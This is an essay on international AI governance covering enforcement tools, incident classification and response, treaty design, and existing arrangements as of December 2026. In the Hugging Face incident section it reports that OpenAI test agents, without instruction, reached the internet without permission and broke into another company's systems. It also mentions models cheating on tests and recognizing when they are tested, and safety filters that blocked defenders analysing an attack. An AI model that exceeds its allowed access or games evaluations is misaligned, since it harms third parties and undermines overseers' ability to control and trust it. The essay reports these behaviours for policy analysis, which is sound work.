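Publicly naming a violator takes few resources, and any state can do it alone. It may worry a company that could lose customers, but it often fails against a determined government. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty in 2014. Russia denied it and kept the missile, and five years later the United States left the treaty.

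The UN Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member. In August 1990 it imposed a near-total trade embargo on Iraq four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. But any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto such a decision, so the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can protect themselves and their friends. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that American support for rebels in Nicaragua was illegal, and the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

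Rules can prevent a single country from vetoing enforcement. Since 1995, a country that wins a case at the World Trade Organization has been able to retaliate unless every member, including the winner, agrees to stop it. But the United States later blocked the appointment of appeal judges. From December 2019 there were too few to hear a case, so a losing country could stall by appealing.

The most credible threat that the United States and China can make against each other is to stop observing the limit themselves. Doing so needs no vote, but it would restart the race that the limit was meant to prevent. An agreement should therefore include smaller penalties to use first, such as suspending chip licences or shared research for a month.

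### The Hugging Face incident

Penalties would have been little use in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI's 37-page technical report, published in August, is the fullest official account. Together with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it gives this order of events:

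| Date | Who knew, and whom they told |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led to an investigation, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI closed some gaps, told the maker of the affected software about a flaw, and resumed testing |
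| 11–13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public, having also told law enforcement; it did not know whose agents they were |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | After a new alert, OpenAI found the link and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the remaining copies of the unreleased models involved |

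Hugging Face noticed the break-in to its systems before OpenAI, whose agents were responsible. For five days, the public knew that an AI system had attacked Hugging Face but not who was running it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he believed there had been no malicious intent. If the target had been a defence ministry, it could have spent those five days suspecting an enemy.

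OpenAI acknowledges that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. An automatic stop for unauthorised internet access would have halted the tests in May, about six weeks before the break-in.

### Deciding what counts as an emergency

The next step after detecting an incident is to classify it, because its class determines whom to warn. Classification under American state laws went badly in the Hugging Face case. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a state official told a hearing in August that this one "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

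Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois define the same four kinds of reportable incident, and that three of the four kinds require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception also shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer may be unable to tell whether it does without an investigation, which the report is supposed to prompt. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or expose a security failure. The company could file a short notice first and add details once it has the problem under control.

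The World Health Organization's rules for disease outbreaks are a simple model for such a threshold. A state must notify the organisation if the answer to any two of four questions is yes. Is the impact on health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Could it spread to other countries? Could it lead to limits on travel or trade? For AI, the last question might be replaced with whether another government could mistake the event for an attack. The Hugging Face incident would have qualified, since it was unexpected and could have spread to other countries because the agents were loose on the open internet. A classification should also record how fast the harm is growing, because that determines how long officials have to decide.

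### A time budget for a stolen model

Suppose a thief starts copying a frontier model's weights and needs 24 hours to finish. The developer takes 12 hours to detect the theft and 24 more to confirm it, and officials then take 48 hours to decide what to do. Containment begins after 84 hours, when the thief has had the full weights for 60 hours. Even if officials decided instantly, containment would begin 12 hours after the copying finished. To stop the theft, someone would have to act between hours 12 and 24, after it is detected but before it is confirmed.

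Another remedy is to slow the thief down. If the data centre limits outgoing traffic so that copying takes 240 hours instead of 24, the 84-hour procedure finishes when the thief has copied about a third of the model, and an incomplete copy is of little use. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic in this way.

Acting before confirmation means acting on some false alarms. Suppose a suspected theft would do $10 billion of harm if it were real. Cutting the model's outside connections for a few hours costs $5 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the theft is real exceeds 0.05 percent. Shutting down a model that banks and hospitals depend on might cost $2 billion, which would require a chance above 20 percent. Security staff should therefore be free to cut connections at once, but a shutdown should require better evidence and the approval of someone more senior.

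Nobody can negotiate such powers in 12 hours, so companies and governments have to agree on them beforehand:

- A company's security staff can disconnect a model or stop a test without asking the people who want the test to finish.
- A named official in each country can order a developer or data centre to stop a job and hand over its records. The order lapses after, say, 72 hours unless a court extends it.
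- Governments warn others who may be affected before they know the cause, through arrangements such as the planned US-China incident channel. A warning does not count as an admission of fault.
- Cloud companies freeze a suspect account and preserve its records when a designated authority abroad asks them to.
- Vetted emergency teams can enter the country and use the AI models they need.

Chatham House, a London research institute, proposes several similar measures, including emergency powers that take effect automatically under preset conditions and remain subject to the courts. It also proposes cross-border technical response teams, starting among allies because they already share intelligence. Allies are the easiest place to start, but this leaves out cases in which a thief's servers are in a rival country.

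The last power on the list is based on Hugging Face's experience. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, they were blocked by safety filters that could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. They instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. A hospital under attack would probably not have such a model ready.

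If the thief finishes copying the model, governments can still warn likely targets and ask hosting companies to remove the copy, but they cannot get it back. Containment then mostly means building better defences against whatever the model can do.

### Who investigates

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, to examine how its agents had behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the examination covered 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local reports that the period covered began on 26 June. Neither period includes May, when OpenAI first saw signs of trouble. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and repaired the damage.

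An airline can't set such limits after a crash. Under international aviation rules, the country where a crash happens leads the investigation, and the countries that built, registered and operated the aircraft can take part. The investigation is meant to prevent another crash rather than to assign blame, which makes people more willing to talk. A similar rule for AI would let the victim's country see the developer's records while protecting the developer's secrets. California's attorney general has opened an investigation of the incident, but it is domestic.

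### Warning people without knowing or telling the cause

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI or a cyberattack. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of an attack or of any link between the failures, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

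A cluster like this is weaker evidence than it looks. If major outages happened at random, averaging one a week, the chance of five or more in a given week would be 0.4 percent, but the chance of at least one such week in a year would be about 17 percent. If outages averaged two a week, the chance of such a week in a year would be 94 percent. An investigator who doesn't know the normal rate can't tell whether the week was unusual.

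"Caused by AI" is hard to define. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI, while the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to repair software flaws that AI had found. If responders had waited for someone to establish AI's role, they would have been too late to help stranded passengers. A response procedure should classify an event by its effects first and determine the cause later, and governments should not retaliate before then.

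The opposite problem arose two weeks later, when officials knew the cause but would not reveal it. On 30 November Anthropic published research on a theoretical attack against newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and gave no details (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The NSA still urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. Eight large technology companies supported the push, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

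Readers could not tell whether the agencies meant Anthropic's research or something else. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The confusion eased on 3 December, when Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reported that Whitehouse had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels.

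In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) objects that the secrecy leaves the public and most security experts with only hints. As he understands it, the cryptographers who know the details have had to promise silence. Keeping the method secret is reasonable because replacing encryption takes years and an attacker could use the method at once. Naming the affected algorithms would have helped defenders decide what to replace first, but it might also have shown attackers with capable AI models where to look. The American agencies should have said on the first day that the discovery was separate from Anthropic's, since that would have given away almost nothing.

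Governments without a classified channel to Washington use much of the same encryption but had only the public statements. They could still act on advice about what to replace without knowing why. Replacing encryption is easier for organisations that can change algorithms without rebuilding their systems. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends this ability because cryptography now develops faster than people are used to.

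### Whether lasting rules need a disaster

Few of these powers exist across borders, and some researchers doubt that states will agree to them outside a crisis. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, March 2026) that durable regimes more often follow a systemic failure than foresight alone. They say a crisis makes the harm from inaction visible, draws in leaders who had ignored the subject and temporarily weakens vetoes.

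Within months of the Chernobyl disaster, states agreed on duties to warn and help each other, but duties to prevent the next accident came slowly and were weaker. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing in public until after a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. By the end of September, states had adopted one convention on early warning of nuclear accidents and another on assistance. They moved quickly because the IAEA had published guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the accident. A general treaty on reactor safety took until 1994, and it has no penalties.

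The response to the 2008 financial crisis also relied on existing institutions. In April 2009 governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. In 2010 a committee that had written banking rules for decades agreed on stricter ones, known as Basel III. Wilkinson and colleagues likewise conclude that rules made after a crisis work best when institutions, experts and monitoring are already in place.

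Other disasters led to much less international action. The accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979 led to no international convention, and the World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after COVID-19 appeared. States have also acted before the worst harm occurred, as they did to protect the ozone layer. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises don't reliably produce good rules, and they count the response to COVID-19 as a cautionary tale.

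The Hugging Face incident is a small test of their argument. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), then asked California to strengthen an AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that three state lawmakers called for a safety pact among companies. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law when Mission Local reviewed the aftermath in September. The incident, which physically hurt nobody, seems to have changed people's demands more than their obligations.

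Alex Bores, one of the three lawmakers, argued against waiting for something worse, telling Mission Local that countries plan their response to an attack before it comes. His argument is strongest where the first disaster could be very large. Suppose the first AI crisis has a 90 percent chance of costing $10 billion and a 10 percent chance of costing $10 trillion. The average cost is about $1 trillion, and 99 percent of that comes from the larger crisis. A crisis that large may also leave few institutions able to learn from it.

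Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to write agreements now and keep them ready, as American officials did with an amendment to the Montreal Protocol years before states adopted it in 2016. An agreement on warning and assistance is the natural one to finish first, because rivals would give up little by joining it and the Paris Declaration of November 2026 already contains a pledge on early warning. Limits on training or release will be harder to agree, but drafts would be useful there too. Officials are also more likely to include an expiry date in emergency powers if they write them before a crisis.

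## Choosing an institution that can adapt and be held to account

Agreements that governments prepare in advance will go out of date, so an institution has to keep revising them and decide how they apply to particular models. It must change its rules about as fast as AI changes, which is easiest for a small body with wide discretion. But it must also not abuse its power or be controlled by the companies and powerful states it regulates, and the usual protections against that (more members, more procedure, less discretion) slow it down.

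### Keeping the rules up to date

Many proposals limit how much computing a developer may use to train a model, counted in operations, the single arithmetic steps that chips perform. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a trend in which the number of operations it takes to reach a given ability falls to a third each year. If nobody lowers a fixed limit for three years, developers can get as much from the permitted operations as they would once have got from 27 times as many. At that rate, slow procedures become very costly:

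| Procedure | Time | Growth in what a fixed limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| Review every two months | 2 months | 1.2 times |
| Montreal Protocol, adjustment of 1990 | 8 months | 2.1 times |
| Yearly meeting of members | 1 year | 3 times |
| Montreal Protocol, amendment of 1990 | 25 months | 10 times |
| Review conference every three years | 3 years | 27 times |
| Review conference every five years | 5 years | 243 times |
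| Climate convention to its Kyoto Protocol | 11 years | 177,000 times |

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that some researchers want reviews every couple of months and others want them at least once a year. The climate figure comes from Villalobos and Maas's *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, which compares when treaties and their protocols took effect. Algorithms could improve more slowly in future, especially if states restricted research on them. But even if the yearly gain were only a factor of 1.5, a fixed limit would allow 86 times as much after eleven years as it did at the start.

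The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a faster procedure. Its parties can tighten the timetable for a chemical already on the list through an "adjustment". They first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. Six months after formal notice, the adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, without ratification (formal approval by each state). Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

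In June 1990 the parties used both procedures. They had originally agreed to halve their use of CFCs, the main chemicals that destroy ozone, by the end of the decade. An adjustment, which took effect in March 1991, changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000. An amendment covering further chemicals took effect in August 1992. Later that year another adjustment brought the CFC deadline for developed countries forward to 1996.

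An AI treaty could divide its rules in the same way. The main text would set out the treaty's aims and the institution's powers, and a technical annex would set the computing limit and the required tests. Members could change the annex by vote. States can accept the risk of being outvoted on narrow matters, but a large cut in the limit would bring many more companies under inspection. The treaty could therefore let members lower the limit by vote by at most a factor of three a year and require an amendment for larger cuts.

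Scheduled reviews can miss a sudden advance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of normal progress. Under their draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

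The expiry date restrains the official, but it also lets either government bring back the old limit by refusing to approve the new one. That veto protects a limit that gets weaker every month. One remedy is to have the limit fall to a third of its level each year unless members vote to stop it. A state that wanted looser rules would then have to persuade other members to stop the cut, rather than block a new limit on its own. Automatic cuts could go too far if progress slowed, so the institution would need to test regularly what models trained at the limit can do.

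Expiry dates suit emergency powers better than basic limits. An official who has to renew an emergency order every month must keep justifying it. But if the basic limit on training also expired, a state could escape it by refusing to renew it.

### Preventing abuse and capture

The number of states that must agree to a change greatly affects how quickly an institution can adapt. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has an independent 5 percent chance of objecting. Two members would both agree about 90 percent of the time, but all the members of a 60-state body would agree only about 5 percent of the time. A two-thirds vote among the 60 would almost always succeed, but states with no AI industry could then impose rules on the few that have one, and those few might leave.

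The Montreal Protocol's double majority reduces this problem. If 12 of the 60 members built frontier models or supplied chips, a change could require 40 votes in all, including at least 7 from those 12. The United States or China could still be outvoted, and limits on frontier models cannot survive unless both countries take part. Both will probably insist on a veto over those limits. In return, other members could reasonably ask that neither have a veto over inspections, appointments or the sharing of benefits.

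A state or company that loses a decision needs written reasons, a deadline and an appeal to someone who did not make the decision. Published reasons also help the institution adapt, because outsiders can see which evidence a rule depends on and notice when that evidence changes. The adjudicator that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose would give the political council findings and recommend action. When a dispute is about the council's own decision, the council should not be free to ignore the result.

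Companies can capture a regulator because they know more than it does. The US aviation regulator left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes of the aircraft later killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. AI developers likewise argue that they can test their models best. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Merlin Stein and others to have private auditors do routine tests and public bodies with security clearance test for critical risks. Rules against staff moving straight from the regulator to a company would also help, though they make it harder for the regulator to recruit people who understand the models.

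An institution can also have a stake in what it regulates. In Cass-Beggs and colleagues' plan, the agency that sets safety standards would also advise on what the joint laboratory may build. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of criticism that it was too lenient with the industry. An AI agency would likewise need to be independent of the laboratory, with separate staff and budgets.

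Inspectors need limits because they could steal secrets or pass them to their own governments. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of a training site, and the technical body would log access to training data. The inspected state would have a say in choosing the team for a surprise inspection, and no state would face more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

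An institution can also fail because it has too few powers to detect or punish violations. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military cause only in 1992.

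States later spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose defence and business secrets. This history is a strong reason to include at least basic inspection rights in the first text of an AI treaty. A state that has already joined without them has little reason to accept them later, especially if it is cheating.

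### How the main proposals differ

| Proposal | What it requires | Who decides | How the rules change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | General duties, with detailed ones in protocols | Member states, with scientific advice | New protocols and revised risk tiers |
| Conditional treaty | Audits above a computing threshold | National AI safety institutes, working as a network | Revisions as research advances |
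| Certification of states | Common standards, and trade limits on states that fail them | An international AI organisation | New standards |
| Halt on superintelligence | No training above a fixed limit | The United States and China | Immediate temporary changes, then approval by both |
| Linked bodies | Different duties in each body | Different members in each body | Each body revises its own rules |

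### Framework conventions

A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that states should explore the idea of such a convention on AI safeguards. He presented it as one option among several. He also said the world might need a body to set common technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union does for telecommunications.

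Villalobos and Maas argue that a framework convention could keep rival blocs inside one regime. Otherwise, the United States and its allies might write one treaty on model safety, and China and countries in the Global South might write another on sharing benefits. In a framework convention, both groups could accept general duties on safety and benefit sharing now and settle the details when they know more about the technology.

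The main drawback of a framework convention is delay. Governments may do no more than its vague initial duties require, and protocols can take decades. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that the need for a framework convention is already a sign of deadlock, so detailed protocols will be hard to agree on too. The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva, which also work through protocols, ran into the same difficulty.

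But a treaty's form does not determine how quickly it takes effect. The Montreal Protocol took effect about four months after its parent convention. Villalobos and Maas therefore propose a hybrid treaty, with firm duties and verification from the start wherever states already agree, and a list of further protocols to negotiate by set dates. The firm duties in the first text are worth more than the list, because governments can meet by the set dates and still fail to agree.

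Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have the political council decide how much risk to accept and a scientific commission estimate how much risk each type of model poses. A model could move to a less restrictive tier without a new treaty if better safety methods reduced its estimated risk. Where scientists disagreed, the most cautious reasonable estimates would guide the decision. That makes sense for irreversible harm, but it gives great influence to whichever credible group is most worried. If estimates of the yearly chance of a catastrophe ranged from 0.001 to 1 percent, the decision would be based on 1 percent. The commission should therefore publish the whole range and the reasons for it.

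A version centred on the United Nations has support in China. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for a UN-centred system in which all countries have a voice and equal access to AI's benefits. A researcher at Cambridge co-led the project, but the writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference itself. The paper argues that export controls and "technological blockades" have made countries less willing to cooperate and have not effectively stopped AI from spreading.

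The complaint about cooperation is fair, but the claim that controls do not work is too strong, given how far Huawei lags behind Nvidia. A UN-centred body would represent more of the people AI affects than a club would, but it would still need the consent of a US government that rejects global regulation. The companies it regulates could also capture it. The paper's listed contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, all of which develop AI models. Their knowledge is useful, but people from regulated companies should not have the final say on the rules.

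### Audits and certificates

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty with a computing threshold above which a model needs close oversight. Auditors would check the model and the developer's information security and risk management. A network of AI safety institutes, government bodies like Britain's AISI, could pause development if it judged from the audits that the risk was unacceptable.

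This approach costs less than a general halt and uses bodies that already exist. But the earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set their first thresholds from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ operations. The highest is 10,000 times the lowest, a gap of more than eight years of progress at the rate in the first table. Starting low and exempting models that prove harmless would be safer than starting high, though it would give the auditors far more work.

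The audits also have to support a decision to stop. AISI said in 2024 that tests could not certify a system as safe, and the problem got worse in 2026 as models cheated on tests and recognized when they were being tested. When the evidence is unclear, the outcome therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. Development continues if auditors must show that a model is dangerous, but stops if developers must show that it is safe. Requiring developers to show safety is better above a high threshold, where a mistake could be irreversible, but below that threshold it would delay many harmless models.

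Secrecy creates another difficulty. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who expect that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own countries. Rival governments would have little reason to trust the results, so they would need the right to see the methods and to request that a mixed team repeat disputed tests.

Robert Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an international organisation should judge states instead of companies. As Scholefield and colleagues describe the plan, the organisation would certify that a state met international standards. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. The organisation could set new standards without a new treaty and would not need to inspect every developer itself.

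Certification would work best on states that need access to other countries' markets. Revoking the certificate of the United States or China would also hurt every other member, so the threat would be hard to believe unless the organisation could start with smaller penalties, such as limits on one type of product.

### A halt on superintelligence

The draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, is the most restrictive of these proposals. It would stop progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They expect developers to build such AI before they know how to make it safe, and think it would then plausibly cause human extinction. Their limits depend on how many operations a developer uses in training:

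- Above $10^{24}$, nobody may train a new model. This is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.
- Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, training needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below $10^{22}$, developers need no approval.
- Nobody may use more than $10^{23}$ operations to train an existing model further.

Within 120 days, states would have to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and move it to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take a week to perform $10^{22}$ operations and two years to perform $10^{24}$, so the owner of a smaller group could not easily train a banned model.

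States would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would continuously monitor how chips at declared sites were used, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Developers would have to submit their code and data before a monitored training run and use only approved methods. States would ban research on more efficient training and better AI chips, and inspectors could interview researchers to check compliance.

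The halt has no end date and could last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for ending it: years of success in solving alignment problems (making AI pursue what people intend), wide agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. But the treaty text does not include these conditions, and nobody has to rule on them by a set date. The United States and China would each have a veto, so either could prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety.

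The first objection is that states will not agree. "It is too late to call for a halt," Balakrishnan said, because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will is missing and suggest building up to the full agreement in stages. That is reasonable for a plan meant to be ready in a crisis, but it does not help with models that companies are training now.

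Others object that a long halt would give up many benefits of more capable general models, although people could keep using existing ones and developing specialised AI for medicine or self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify such a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. Someone who shares that estimate could reasonably accept decades of delay, but someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the risk is speculative would see an enormous loss for little benefit.

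The draft also concentrates power in two governments. The United States and China would initially be the only members of its executive council, and they could amend the treaty without the consent of the other parties. They would fund the regular budget, so either could weaken the institution by withholding money. The technical body would have to give them everything it received, including other states' declarations. A surprise inspection would need both governments' approval, so either could block one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better default, because a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop it.

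Enforcement raises the same problem. As a last resort, a state could sabotage or bomb another's AI sites, and other parties would have to treat a measured attack as legitimate. The council would review the attack, but if the United States or China had carried it out, that country could veto a finding against itself. Before leaving the agreement, a state would have to give up or disable its larger groups of AI chips.

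Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny, because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. That is a good argument against having no rules, but a much weaker one against a halt with the same computing limits, an independent court, a wider council and fewer powers to attack.

The draft mainly restricts training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Scher and colleagues warn that if developers trained models that could do this before a halt began, states would also have to control how people use them, which is more intrusive. AI agents are now breaking into companies on their own, and developers hold stronger models internally, so a halt that began now would probably need those controls too.

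### Several bodies instead of one

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects several overlapping bodies, rather than a single agency, to do this work. Together they would build scientific understanding, set standards, share benefits and protect collective security. Climate policy already works this way, with treaties, scientific panels, funds and smaller groups of states.

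Several bodies can make progress at the same time, and some can start without a treaty. Each can have the members it needs, since some rules require more states to take part than others. Separate bodies also make capture less dangerous, because a company or government that gained control of one would not control the rest.

But nobody would be in charge overall. If no body's mandate clearly covered a dangerous model, each could blame the others. States could also take a case to the most lenient body or set up a new one, and they have already begun to form rival groupings. The Carnegie Endowment suggests agreeing on shared principles early to limit this. For emergencies and frontier models, governments should also name one body responsible for each decision, because principles would not be enough.

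A sensible choice for governing frontier models would be a small body that can adjust its limits as the Montreal Protocol's parties do, with inspection rights from the start and a court it does not control. The United States and China would probably still demand a veto over the limits. They should not also have a veto over the court, because the court could not then rule against the two states most able to abuse the system.

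## Testing the arrangements that exist in December 2026

No institution yet combines adjustable limits on frontier models with inspection rights and an independent court. By December 2026 governments and companies had produced panels, pledges, one treaty and one regional law. Eight of these arrangements reach beyond a single country. Most are too new to have a track record, so a rating has to be based mainly on the obligations in their texts.

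### What the texts contain

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and report each year on AI's risks and benefits, but they may not prescribe policy. Governments discuss the findings at the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body deals with military AI, and the United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing the panel's members.

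Guterres said that 111 of the countries taking part in the Dialogue had never joined a discussion on AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The panel has begun to publish short briefs. In one from 22 November, it recommends that countries test AI in their own languages, because models can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. A safety filter that passed its tests in English may fail in another language.

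The government institutes that test AI have their own group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The institutes run the same tests on the same models and compare results, because small differences in set-up can change a score. The network has no right of access to models, so each institute depends on its own government's powers or on the developer's goodwill.

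The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies' use of AI, though they can choose how. They must assess risks, offer remedies for human rights violations caused by AI, consider banning uses that violate human rights, and report to a conference of the parties within two years. The treaty leaves out national defence, lets states exempt national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use. The United States signed under President Biden but will not be bound unless it ratifies.

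The EU's AI Act is the only one of the eight arrangements with fines. Since August 2025 it has required developers that offer new general-purpose models in the EU to document them. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

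Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to withdraw it from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code adds detail, such as a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The Act exempts military uses and most research and testing before a model goes on the market.

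The other four arrangements date from the autumn of 2026. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched a short appeal, printed in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Leaders from 20 states and the European Commission signed at the launch. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026).

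French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the 9 November meeting that produced the Paris Declaration, or Paris Call. Government.nl lists nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, accountability for developers, and early warning of serious incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the talks, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

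The list of signatories has kept changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked states to agree on a multilateral risk management framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do this alone. Countries would use it to build their own safety systems. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said before the summit that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation.

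The summit also called for investment in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed shared regional pools of chips. Gill said high-income countries have 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley wanted a firmer protection than training and equipment. She said that when a small state buys a model, the terms of sale should let it cut the model off.

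The newest arrangement is a set of ten principles that came out of a meeting King Charles III convened at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, published them on 4 December. Their themes, set out in the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), include service to people and the environment, prudence at the frontier, human accountability and a fair sharing of benefits. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) explains that the foundation does not intend the principles as a system of regulation and that they carry no penalties.

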